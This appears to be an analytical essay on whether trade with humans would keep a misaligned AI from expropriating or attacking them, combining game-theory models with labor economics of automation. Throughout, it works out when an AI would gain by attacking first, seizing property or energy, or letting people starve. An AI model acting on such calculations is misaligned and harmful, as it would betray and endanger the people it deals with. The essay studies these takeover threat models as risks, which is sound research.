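A value that falls by a fixed percentage each round never reaches zero, so the shrinking sale has no last round. Real trade would probably have one, because deals cost something to arrange. If arranging each sale costs both sides 0.02, and the gain from trade starts at 2 and falls by 1% a round, sales stop being worthwhile after 459 rounds. Parties who know this can tell which sale will be their last, so backward induction rules out that sale and all the earlier ones.

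The effect on expropriation is more dangerous if people can attack too. If people have the same payoffs as the AI in the 1,386-round example, each side does better from round 1,386 on to attack than to trade for another round. In round 1,385, each side therefore expects an attack in the next round. Waiting would leave it with about 1,000, while attacking first would bring 5,000, so both sides attack in round 1,385 instead. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both sides attack in the first round and get 1,000 each, although trading forever would have been worth 6,669 to each.

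Salib conceded this early conflict in the interview with Filan, for the case where both sides can see that trade will soon run out. Salib and Goldstein add in a footnote that cooperation emerges in their model only if the number of rounds isn't fixed in advance.

Salib made an exception for a very distant end. If trade will run out in two million years, and the players don't know whether they will exist by then, he thought they could treat the game as having no end. Distance alone doesn't justify this. The AI in the example has δ = 0.999, so it puts almost no value on anything that happens a million rounds from now, yet an attack that was certain to come in round one million would still undo the peace one round at a time, working backward. The players' uncertainty about their own survival is a better reason, because it means they can't be sure they will ever face the last round.

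### Doubt about the other player

Backward induction requires each player to be sure how the other will reason at every step. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a little doubt can be enough to make the induction fail.

In their main model, two players, whom we can call the buyer and the seller, face a known number of rounds. The buyer thinks there is a small probability q that the seller can play only tit for tat, starting with an honest deal. The seller is actually selfish. If the seller cheats an honest buyer, the buyer learns that the seller is selfish, so backward induction applies and neither deals honestly again. A selfish seller therefore has a reason to imitate tit for tat, and the buyer has a reason to deal honestly too.

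Kreps and colleagues calculate how long this must last. With the payoffs of the monthly sale, a selfish seller is certain to imitate tit for tat as long as more than 6/q + 2 rounds remain, where q is the probability the buyer assigns to facing a tit-for-tat player. That is 62 rounds if q is 10% and 602 if it is 1%. These numbers don't depend on the length of the relationship, so with a million rounds to go, even a q of 1% keeps the seller honest for more than 99.9% of them. Honesty may last longer than this, since Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Andreoni and Miller, tested the model in a laboratory and found that it predicted play well.

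Honest trade can continue even when the buyer knows that the seller is selfish, as long as the seller isn't sure that the buyer knows. The seller keeps dealing honestly, hoping to seem unselfish, and the buyer pretends to be deceived because honest trade is better for both of them.

The kind of doubt matters, however. In a second model, the doubt is about whether the other player prefers honest dealing to cheating an honest partner. Honest trade is then possible only if both sides are in doubt, and even so it is only one of the possible outcomes. If people are unsure whether an AI prefers honest dealing, but everybody knows that people would cheat in the last round, the only equilibrium is cheating throughout.

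Every round in these models has the same stakes, but falling stakes would make a reputation less valuable. If each sale is 1% smaller than the last, all future sales add up to at most 100 sales of today's size, however many there are. A 10% doubt could still keep the seller honest, because it requires the equivalent of only about 62 rounds, but a 1% doubt requires about 602, which is more than 100, so the calculation no longer guarantees honesty. A reputation for honest dealing also can't protect people's property once seizing it is worth more than all remaining trade.

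### Endings that nobody can date

The parties might instead be unsure when trade will end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages...* shows that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. Common knowledge is a demanding condition because it requires that both players know the number, that both know the other knows it, and so on without end. In *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, Salmi (2024) gives each player a private deadline by which the game must end and finds that cooperation can survive even when the two deadlines are strongly correlated.

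So an AI and its customers might each have a good idea of when human work will lose its value and still deal honestly for a long time. But these results show only that this is possible, since mutual cheating from the first round is also an equilibrium.

*Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons* (Bernheim and Dasgupta, 1995) studies games that have no fixed last round but in which the discount factor falls toward zero, for instance because each round is less likely than the one before to be followed by another. Payoffs that shrink by a larger percentage each round have the same effect.

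Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, use a small example to show why a game that goes on forever may support no more cooperation than one with a fixed end. Two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator loses 3. The discount factor starts close to 1 and falls toward 1/2 without ever reaching it. The players never cooperate, even if the discount factor stays close to 1 for a very long time. If the payoff for defecting alone is 4 instead of 5, they can cooperate forever.

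The two versions have different outcomes because of what happens in the distant future. When the discount factor is close to 1/2, all later cooperation is worth just over 2. In the first version, defecting brings an extra 3, so cooperation eventually fails, and backward induction then rules it out in every earlier round. In the second version, defecting brings only an extra 2, which is always slightly less than later cooperation is worth. The distant future also decided the outcome in the deposits example, where early trade was very valuable but couldn't make up for what both sides expected later.

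When the discount factor falls all the way to zero, as in Bernheim and Dasgupta's games, cooperation can survive if the players can vary how much they cooperate, but not if they can only choose between honesty and cheating. Suppose a seller chooses how much care to take over each order. Starting from the level that suits the seller best, a small extra amount *a* of care costs the seller about *a*² and is worth about *a* to the buyer. At *a* = 0.1 the cost is a tenth of the benefit, and at *a* = 0.01 it is a hundredth. If both sides can do each other favors of this kind, they can keep cooperating on a smaller and smaller scale, because the temptation to stop shrinks faster than the benefit.

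Bernheim and Dasgupta found exactly how fast the discount factor can fall before cooperation becomes impossible. Let δₜ be the discount factor in round t. Under some technical conditions, cooperation is possible only if the sum of (ln δₜ)/2ᵗ over all rounds is finite. Cooperation is possible even if the discount factor halves every round, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8, but not if it is squared every round, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/16 to 1/256.

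Even a definite last sale doesn't have to undermine honesty in the earlier ones if the parties still have something to settle afterwards. Benoît and Krishna divide any repeated game into a series of rounds and an "end-game", and show that cooperation is possible in the earlier rounds if the end-game contains a large enough threat. Suppose that after the last sale, an AI and its customers must adopt one of two technical standards. The better one is worth 5 to each side and the worse one 2, and neither works unless both sides adopt it. They could agree to use the better standard if the last sale was honest and the worse one if it wasn't. At δ = 0.9, a side that cheats in the last sale gains an extra 2 but loses 2.7 afterwards, so it does better by being honest. The threat is believable because neither side could do better by adopting a different standard on its own.

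This works only if people still have some part in the AI's affairs after they stop selling to it. In *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, Milchtaich and Weiss (2002) consider another way cooperation could survive a known end, in which cooperating changes the players so that they find defecting less and less attractive. That could happen to an AI whose dealings with people shaped its goals, but it would then have a reason to be honest besides future business.

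### The side that is losing power

Even if the parties can't predict when trade will end, one of them may expect to be much weaker by then. Filan thought humans would be in this position. He argued that it is easier to improve code than human bodies, and easier to add a few more chips to a training run than to attach another brain to a human fetus.

Salib and Goldstein call the danger a Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who wrote that Athens's growing power made war with Sparta inevitable. Drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, they argue that a side that is strong now but expects to be weak later may prefer to fight while it can still win, because it will have to make large concessions if it waits.

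The side that is gaining power can't make a believable promise. Suppose the world's resources yield 1 unit a round and that, as in Salib and Goldstein's example of an even fight, people can expect 0.4 a round from a war today. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, war is worth 4 to them in total. From the next round on, the AI would be so strong that people could hope for at most about 0.1 a round from any peaceful division.

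Both sides would prefer to share everything equally forever, which would be worth 5 to each. But the AI would have no reason to keep sharing equally once it became stronger, so people can count only on what it hands over today. Even if it handed over everything today, peace would be worth only about 1.9 to people, and they would do better to attack.

A slower shift in power is less dangerous. Suppose people's expected payoff from war fell from 0.4 to 0.35 by the next round, and they could count on at least that much from then on. The AI could make peace worth up to 4.15 to them by conceding enough today, so they would have no reason to fight. If the payoff fell to 0.3 instead, peace would be worth at most 3.7 and they would attack. Slowing the growth of AI's power could therefore prevent a war even if it didn't change who ended up stronger.

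Salib and Goldstein argue that trade lets both sides escape the trap by making them richer. Trade does give them more to lose from war, but to offset the sudden shift in the example, it would have to bring people about 0.21 a round, or a fifth of what all the world's resources yield.

It might be reasonable for people to keep trading if AIs were selling cures for diseases. People's decision depends on their own gain from trade, which could keep growing even as the AIs' gain fell. But the AIs would keep selling only as long as they wanted something in return. If AIs become stronger just as human work loses its value, people could lose the benefits of trade at about the same time as they lose the ability to defend themselves.

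The AI's position is usually the opposite. If it expects to grow stronger, it can wait, because the prize will be easier to take later. That changes if it thinks it might miss its chance. Suppose there is a 1% risk each round that a rival or a newer model will get to the prize of 5,000 first. At δ = 0.999, the AI then loses about 55 by waiting a round, instead of 5. The AI whose gain from trade started at 10, and which would have traded for 1,386 rounds, now attacks at once. An AI that expected people to strike first would do the same. Salib pointed out that it doesn't help if only one side wants to fight today, because that side then has an even stronger reason to fight.

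### Whether it is better not to know

Salib told Filan that his argument depends heavily on people's comparative advantage not obviously being about to run out. Filan asked whether people should therefore avoid researching how long the advantage will last, or perhaps research it but not tell the AI what they find. Salib replied that both parties need to think they could keep gaining from trade indefinitely. He said one possible way to achieve this was for people not to work out the answer and to hope that AIs didn't either.

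Letting only one side know when trade would stop being worthwhile wouldn't give much protection. If only the AI knew, people would trade in good faith until it attacked them, and if only people knew, they would have a reason to attack first. The secret could prolong the peace, but mostly for the benefit of the side that held it.

An AI doesn't need a forecast to decide when to attack. As long as its gain from trade only falls, it can compare each round's gain with that round's interest on the prize and attack once the gain is smaller. Not knowing the future would keep the two sides from racing to strike first, but it wouldn't keep the AI from attacking at that point.

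Uncertainty about whether the gain will recover could have a larger effect. Suppose the gain has dropped to 4, below the threshold of 5, but the AI thinks there is a small chance each round that people will find a new kind of work that brings it 20 a round from then on. If they did, trade would be worth 20,000 to an AI with δ = 0.999. Waiting one more round is worthwhile if the chance is better than about one in 15,000. A patient AI might therefore leave people alone for a long time because of the small chance that they would become useful again, provided it was confident that it could still take the prize later.

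Salib didn't want to rely on ignorance. He thought people should generally try to learn more about the future to help them shape it. He suggested using the years in which trade is clearly worthwhile to bring AIs under the law. The first AI with human-level abilities might keep its rights to make contracts and own property only if it complied with rules that slowed AI progress without stopping it. Whether it would agree depends on its alternatives. It would give up the chance of a larger gain later in return for a lower risk of a fight now.

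If such rules halved the rate at which the gain from trade fell, from 0.05% to 0.025% a round, the AI in the example would wait about 2,770 rounds instead of 1,386. People would have more time, but attacking would still become worthwhile on a date that both sides could work out. To remove that date, the rules would have to keep the gain from ever falling below 5.

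## Comparative advantage and how long human work stays worth buying

Gains from trade can restrain an AI only as long as human work is worth enough to it. Salib and Goldstein expect people to lose their last absolute advantage eventually, but they think comparative advantage could keep trade going long after that, perhaps indefinitely.

### Buying from someone who is worse at everything

Alice, the tax lawyer in the example, would give up $500 of client work to prepare the return herself. If she pays Betty, the slower accountant, $300 to do it, she comes out $200 ahead. Betty gains too, provided she would earn less than $300 doing something else in that time.

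Alice's skill at tax returns still matters. If she could do the return in 15 minutes, she would give up $250 of client work by doing it herself, which is less than Betty's fee. Alice would be better off hiring Betty again if her own rate for client work rose above $1,200 an hour.

Salib and Goldstein then imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. There are infinitely many, so it never runs out of work it values. It is better than people at everything, including looking after its own server racks. But it can't use the same computing power to steer a maintenance robot and to find primes. It might do better to hire a person to look after the racks and offer in exchange something it can easily produce, such as the formula for a vaccine.

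Salib told Filan that the more capable such an AI became, the longer it could go on trading with people. That follows only if the AI improves faster at finding primes than at maintenance. If it becomes ten times as efficient at both, hiring a person for maintenance saves a tenth as much computing power, but each unit of computing power finds ten times as many primes. The person's work is then worth the same number of primes as before, and it is worth fewer if the AI improves faster at maintenance.

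People might also stay better than AIs at a few tasks for a long time. Salib and Goldstein suggest that training data for some work may be hard to get, that robots may lack the sensitivity of human hands, and that AIs trained on human writing might prefer to have people do certain things. Salib and Goldstein don't rely on any of this lasting.

### Scarce chips and scarce energy

Alice hires Betty because Alice's time is limited. An AI can copy itself, so time doesn't limit it in the same way. But it needs chips and electricity to run the copies, and one of these is likely to be its binding constraint, the input that limits how much more it can do. Salib and Goldstein say trade will last only if human labor uses little of that input and the AI always has another valuable use for more of it.

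An AI that is short of chips can save computing power by hiring people, because people don't need chips to live. But they do need energy, about 2.3 kilowatt-hours' worth of food a day. If a robot could do a day's work on one kilowatt-hour, an AI that was short of energy would waste at least 1.3 kilowatt-hours by feeding a worker instead. A rise in the value of energy wouldn't help the worker, because it would make the robot and the worker more expensive in the same proportion. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

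In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Smith (2024) argues that computing power is the scarce input, and Salib and Goldstein draw on this argument. In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. The same computing power would produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, so it makes sense to leave the appointment to the human doctor, even though the AI would produce five times as much value in it.

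Smith also sees the danger in energy, because AI could become so valuable that its owners bid up energy prices until people couldn't afford fuel or food. Smith doubts this will happen, partly because of Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of building a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed much less, so something other than energy must be making chips hard to produce. But a more expensive factory doesn't mean more expensive computing. The performance of leading chips has doubled about every two years, so it quadruples in the time a factory's cost doubles. Rock's law is evidence that chip production has bottlenecks besides energy, but not that computing power will stay scarce.

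In a later repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith complained that readers had taken the essay as a guarantee. Smith had argued that people could keep well-paid jobs if there were limits on AI that didn't apply to people. Smith now wants laws to keep data centers from using too much of the land and energy that people need. That makes the argument depend partly on governments, and an AI that wanted more computing power would have a reason to work against such laws.

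### A hiring rule

The same arithmetic runs through all these examples. Let q be the computing power an AI would need to do a task itself, and v what a unit of that computing power is worth in its best other use. Let w be the person's pay, and c the cost of dealing with the person, which includes finding, instructing and checking them. The AI gains by hiring when

w + c < q × v.

Suppose a task would take the AI 100 units of computing power (q), each worth $5 elsewhere (v), and dealing with a person costs $50. The AI would then pay a person up to $450 to do the task. If better software cuts q by a factor of 13, to about 7.7 units, hiring saves the AI only about $38 of computing power. That is less than the cost of dealing with the person, so the AI wouldn't hire them even if they worked for free. For the AI to pay up to $450 again, v would also have to rise 13-fold, to $65.

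The rule gives an upper limit on pay when a person can do the job as well as the AI. The value of the person's work sets another limit. In Smith's example, leaving the appointment to a human saves $2,000 of computing power, but nobody would pay more than $200 for the appointment.

Readers told Smith that computing power would become too cheap for any of this to matter. Smith replied that more AI would make society richer, and a richer society would want more from AI, so v would keep rising without limit. That may be so, but v would have to rise as fast as q falls, and Smith gives no reason to expect that. As computing power grows, some of it also goes to less valuable uses. Suppose there is enough for the engineering job and one more, and the best remaining use besides medicine is worth $700. Using the extra computing power as a doctor produces $1,000. Using it for the other job and leaving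 the appointment to the human produces $900, of which the human contributes $200. The human doctor loses the work even though engineering is still worth $2,000.

In the $450 example, an AI that pays $300 gains $150 from the hire. If many AIs compete for a few workers, they will bid the pay up to nearly $450 and gain almost nothing from each hire. An AI that then cheated a worker and could never hire that person again would lose very little. If workers are plentiful, pay is low and the AI has more to lose. High wages therefore don't prove that AIs have a strong reason to deal honestly with people. An AI would lose more if all workers refused to deal with it, because it would also lose help with the tasks on which people save it the most computing power.

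### Pay that nobody could live on

Comparative advantage means that both sides can gain from trade at some price, but it doesn't guarantee that the price will buy enough food. Barnett (2025) makes this objection in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, and *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that the principle doesn't determine how many jobs there will be.

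Barnett's argument is about AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meaning here AI that can take a person's place in any job. Adding such AIs to the economy is like adding workers. Barnett starts from a standard formula for output,

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ,

where L is labor, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage is what one more worker adds to output, or a A Lᵃ⁻¹ Kᵇ. Suppose *a* is 0.6. If the labor supply grows a hundredfold while capital and technology stay the same, the wage falls by 84%. If capital also grows a hundredfold, land and other things that nobody can make more of still hold output back. With *a* + *b* = 0.9, the wage falls by 37%, and technology has to improve by 58% to make up for it.

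Barnett thinks technology could well improve fast enough to keep wages above subsistence for many years. It can't keep improving that fast forever, since even 1% annual growth for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹. In an economy of human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence, because people die and labor becomes scarce again, which pushes wages back up. AIs would remove that floor, because they could keep working for whatever it cost to run them. Barnett guesses there is a one-in-three chance of wages falling below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within a hundred.

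Salib and Goldstein reply that if AIs value working chips enough, people could become very rich even from humble work such as maintaining servers. But Salib agreed with Filan that nothing guarantees a living wage, and that an oversupply of workers could push pay almost to zero. Even then, trade could continue. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to have other income. Those people could still choose to work for a dollar an hour, and an AI would gain more from hiring them at that price than at a higher one.

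### The cost of giving instructions

Filan raised a different problem with the server racks. They might be so finely tuned that a person could touch some parts only with a certain kind of broom and couldn't touch other parts at all. Explaining this to the person could take an AI more effort than doing the work itself. Salib accepted that this kind of effort can prevent trades that would otherwise benefit both sides.

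People sometimes make a similar point by saying that we don't trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that we would if we could talk to them. Ants could clean the inside of pipes, keep other insects off crops and carry glue into small cracks. A million of them eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost roughly $3 in sugar. Grace guesses that they would clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 a day, probably less than a human cleaner would charge. But we have no way to tell them what we want or that we would pay for it. AIs can talk to people, so this obstacle wouldn't arise. People also wouldn't have to understand everything an AI thinks, since even a simple deal with ants, in which they left our houses in return for a plate of honey, would be worth making.

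Grace shows that communication would be possible, but Filan's worry is that it might cost too much. If the AI uses its own computing power to instruct and check a worker, the cost of dealing with that person rises along with v. Let m be the computing power this takes. The hiring rule becomes

w < (q − m) × v.

In the $450 example, m is 10 units. After the 13-fold cut in q, the AI needs 7.7 units to do the task itself and 10 to have a person do it. It won't hire anyone at any value of v, because hiring a person now uses more computing power than it saves. A comment on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* compares this to letting a toddler cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients, where the cook may lose by accepting the help even though it's free.

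The AI might get better at instructing people as quickly as it gets better at doing the work. It could also write one set of instructions for a million workers, which would make m tiny for each one. Filan's objection would therefore be weaker for routine jobs that many people do in the same way than for unusual ones.

Grace also points out, less comfortingly, that AIs may one day be able to do everything people can, whereas we can't do many of the things ants can. Grace expects people to have niche uses for a while, though not forever.

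### Replacing people

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, raise the possibility that an AI would replace people with better trading partners, which might be copies of itself or robots that work faster and need less explanation. If these run on the same scarce chips, a person can still be cheaper to hire. The hiring rule stays the same because q already includes the computing power the AI would use to get the work done without people.

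The objection is stronger if the replacement needs very little computing power, as a simple sweeping robot might. It is also stronger if people use resources that the replacement could use. An AI that leaves a worker land for a house and a field gives up whatever it could have produced there, which can be worth much more than the worker's pay.

The usual example is horses, which had a comparative advantage in pulling things, yet their numbers collapsed once there were motor vehicles. Smith explains that horses needed city land for stables and people's time for their care, and both became more valuable in other uses. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* puts the American horse population at about 20 million in 1912 and 4.5 million in 1959. It has since recovered to more than 6 million, which the commenter attributes to people's enjoyment of riding.

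*AGI will not make labor worthless* replies that AIs won't be a near-perfect substitute for people, the way engines were for horses. It adds that people, unlike horses, can use new technology and capital to become more productive, and that people own the AIs, so they can spend the proceeds on one another's work. That ownership helps human wages, but it gives AIs little reason to deal honestly with people. A misaligned AI that controls its own earnings won't spend them on haircuts, and people paying each other for haircuts gives the AI nothing to lose by cheating them.

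### Taking what people own

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes the more basic point that horses never traded with anyone. The economist David Ricardo developed the theory of comparative advantage with an example in which England and Portugal exchange cloth and wine. Each country could make both goods itself, so it would trade only if that left it better off. A horse couldn't refuse to work and leave. If England had conquered Portugal, England's ruler would still have wanted each country to make what it was relatively good at, but the Portuguese might have got nothing in return.

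*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* shows how tempted an AI could be to take things from people instead of trading with them. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, they get both hamburgers for the energy they would have used to make one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. Both gain from the trade, but if the AI took the person's 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos.

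So trade saves the AI 10 joules, and theft would bring it 10,000. If the AI would lose only this trade when a theft failed, theft would have the higher expected return at a success rate of just over one in a thousand. The example assumes that energy is the scarce input, which is the worst case for people. If chips are scarce, seizing people's food doesn't help the AI, though seizing a data center does. In either case, the theory of comparative advantage compares trade with self-sufficiency and leaves out theft, which is a third option for an AI that can take what it wants.

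People could sell the AI their resources instead of waiting for it to take them, but as Salib and Goldstein accept, that trade lasts only until the resources are sold. If people sold a twentieth of their original chip factories every year, they would have none left after 20 years. After that, the AI's gain from trade would depend on human work, unless people had leased the factories instead of selling them.

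### Wages when machines can do everything

Economists who model full automation disagree about whether it would hurt wages. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by the computing power a machine needs to do each one. Machines take over the easiest tasks first. If there is no limit to how hard tasks can be, and enough of them are very hard, people always have work and wages can rise forever. If the abilities of the human brain set a limit, machines eventually take over every task and wages collapse.

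Wages can collapse before that point. Once machines have taken over enough tasks, there are too many people for the work that is left, and some of them have to compete with machines directly. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, a burst of automation makes wages collapse in this way, but they recover once enough capital has accumulated to make human labor scarce again. In their two AGI scenarios, machines can do everything within 20 years or within five, and wages collapse as the economy gets close to full automation.

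Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, expects people to keep earning positive wages. In this model, AIs can do any work, but the work takes computing power that has other uses. A person who does the same work as AIs therefore earns the value of the computing power needed to replace them. In terms of the hiring rule, pay rises to q × v, and an AI that pays this much gains nothing from an individual hire.

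Restrepo explains why AIs would take on every kind of work that the economy needs in order to grow, such as producing energy or maintaining infrastructure. Ricardo's theory might seem to suggest that they would specialize in some of it and leave the rest to people. But if only people did part of it, that part would stay the same size while everything the AIs did kept growing, and it would be profitable to move computing power into the human part as well. People might keep other work to themselves, such as hospitality or live performance, because the economy can grow without more of it. Even there, pay can't rise above the cost of having an AI do the job.

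A small example helps explain why wages collapse in one model but not the other. Suppose output is √(x₁x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of work done on two tasks. People can supply one unit of work in total, and machines can supply 100 units on any task they can do.

| | Output | Human wage | Output lost if people stop working |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 0.5 | 0.5 | all of it |
| Machines can do one task | 10 | 5 | all of it |
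| Machines can do both tasks | 50.5 | 0.5 | 1% |

The wage rises tenfold when machines take over the first task, because only people can then do the other. It falls back to where it started when machines can do both. Korinek and Suh describe a fall like the one from 5 to 0.5. Restrepo proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as they did in an economy with no computing power. That compares the last row with the first, so both accounts can be right. Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, object to Restrepo's comparison because today's economy is already partly automated, so workers have more to lose than the proof suggests.

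The last column matters more for honest dealing than the wage does. People in the last row earn as much as they did without machines, but if they all refused to work, output would fall by only 1%. In Restrepo's model, the share of output that would be lost shrinks toward zero as computing power grows, while pay holds up.

Restrepo's figures give a rough idea of how long that might take. A human brain may perform between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and the world's computers about 10²¹, the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. For computers to match eight billion brains, their capacity would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to eight million, or 16 to 23 doublings. If AIs can do the same work with much less computing power than a brain uses, people's share will shrink sooner.

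In the basic version of Restrepo's model, the value of computing power, v, falls to a fixed level as computing power becomes plentiful, contrary to what Smith expects. But when AIs also do science, better technology lets each unit of computing power produce more, so both v and wages can keep rising, though more slowly than total output. This supports Smith on pay, but people's share of output still goes to zero.

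Scarce natural resources make the outlook worse. Korinek and Suh find that a fixed supply of a resource such as minerals can halt growth and lower wages. They also find that wages could keep rising if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. These jobs would protect people's incomes, but an AI that doesn't care whether a judge is human would gain nothing from reserving them.

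Newer models add reasons why the fall might be slower or less complete. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that labor income can survive even as the last human tasks disappear, provided technology makes the remaining workers productive enough or capital grows fast enough. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), pay can rise for people who can check AIs' work, because they are scarce. An AI might well want to buy these checks if its customers wouldn't trust it otherwise.

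*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) looks at organizations rather than individual workers. In its example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. Weakness at either task lowers a worker's overall competence, which is only 1.8 for each of them. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers reaches 5. An AI that scored 4 at each task would be more competent overall than any of these workers but less competent than the team.

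People keep their jobs in this model partly because AIs are poor at working together. A firm's best size depends on how well its members coordinate. At a coordination score of 0.75, the score of the human coders and writers, the best size is six workers. At 0.9 it is about 16, and at 0.99 it is 174. At 1 there is no limit, and a single firm of AIs can drive out human firms. Human employment could therefore hold up for years while AIs got better at every task, then drop suddenly when they learned to coordinate. Imas and colleagues report that coordination was still difficult for AIs in 2026. OpenAI researchers who ran thousands of agents on open mathematical problems found that the agents easily fell into working separately instead of dividing up the work.

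### What AI companies still buy

AI companies were short of chips in late 2026, which is the better case for human workers. The market researcher IDC estimated that AI orders and supply agreements take up about half of the world's capacity for making memory chips (*Android Authority*, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, December 2026). *Fortune* reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, November 2026).

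AI was also starting to compete with people for energy and land. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (*Political Wire*, November 2026) describes votes on 41 local measures in ten American states. Opponents of data centers complained about electricity bills and water use. Local restrictions on data centers are close to what Smith recommends, since they keep computing power scarce and leave more energy for people.

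But scarce chips haven't kept AI work expensive. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question for a model to answer 75% of the questions correctly on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

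These costs are in dollars, so they already reflect the price of computing power as well as the amount used. If that price is a fair guide to what computing power is worth elsewhere, Epoch AI was measuring q × v itself, the most that an AI would pay a person for the same work. Any rise in v had been far too small to offset the fall in q. The estimate covers test questions rather than whole jobs, and it leaves out the cost of fitting an AI into a workplace. Still, the decline is much faster than some economists had allowed for. Neil Thompson and colleagues cite a study of computer vision that found people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. With a 13-fold annual decline, the cost would fall as far in about five and a half years as it would in 20 years of halving.

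Companies still paid people to direct the work. GitHub used AI agents to rebuild a program of more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. One engineer, supported by a team, drove most of the project, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (*Engineer's Codex*, November 2026). The AI bill was about $120,000, and the engineer thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Imas and colleagues see the same pattern more widely, with no large effect on total employment, but smaller startups, fewer layers of management, and steady or rising demand for experienced managers.

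Routine work was doing less well. Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call centers employed 5.3% fewer people than at the peak in December 2023. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of those who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

Skilled human judgment may not stay worth buying for long either. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared people with AI models at choosing which experiments to run in eight open-ended AI research tasks. A separate coding agent ran the experiments for both. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. AI models' efficiency on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

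The result matters for the hiring rule because the experts' choices used up computing power. If the AI needed 100 units of compute for its experiments, the best human would need 230, so hiring that person would waste 130 units. Unless the AI used more than 130 units deciding what to run, it would do better without the expert, even if the expert worked for free. A higher v would only increase the loss. For this kind of work, human labor fails Salib and Goldstein's requirement that it use little of the scarce input, even though the person's body needs no chips.

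AI agents had also begun to spend money. *Fortune* reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026) that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can make purchases through accounts their users connect. But Dots spend their users' money for their users' purposes, so even if they hired many people, that would be weak evidence of what a misaligned AI with its own money would buy.

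## Reasons to stay honest that do not depend on what humans can sell

Under the hiring rule, an AI stops paying for human work once dealing with a person costs more than the computing power their work saves. But people might still have money to spend, because those who own land or shares have an income without working. An AI that sells them medical advice has the same reason as a shopkeeper to give good advice, since it can use their money to buy what it wants from other AIs.

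This reason applies to each AI seller separately. AIs as a group gain nothing from customers who live on income from property, because those customers pay with money that AIs' own work produced. If people own a tenth of the world's capital, AIs could take that property and keep that tenth of the income. So whether AIs deal honestly with these customers depends on whether AIs respect the customers' property.

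### People who live on property

Assadi argues that AIs would respect human property if they owned property too. They would have the right to earn wages, refuse work, make contracts and own things such as land and shares. Salib and Goldstein want similar rights but expect AIs to keep buying human labor. Assadi's argument allows for people to live entirely on income from what they own.

Assadi's main example is Alaska. Excluding federal property, everything in the state is worth roughly $1 trillion, or about $3,000 for every other American. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they could easily win a war over it. He thinks they hold back partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mostly because taking Alaskans' property would make every other owner wonder whose was next, and people who expect to lose what they build have little reason to build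 it.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan doubted that this carries over to AIs. He pointed out that Alaskans would fight back, and that other Americans can easily imagine being Alaskan. He also argued that property rights are useful because they get productive people to work and invest, which is no reason to extend them to people who produce nothing.

### The collapse under war communism

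Assadi cites Soviet Russia as evidence of the damage that expropriation can do. Between 1918 and 1921, under a policy later known as war communism, the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation, suppressed private trade and seized grain from peasants. Assadi told AXRP that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

These figures are roughly right. *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison, 2011) estimates that, on the territory that became the Soviet Union, the output of large-scale industry fell by 84% between 1913 and 1921, that of all industry by about 74%, and that of agriculture by 55%, while income per head fell by 63%. But part of the decline came before the Bolsheviks took power. The First World War had already lowered income per head by 23% by 1917, and income per head then fell by about half over the next four years.

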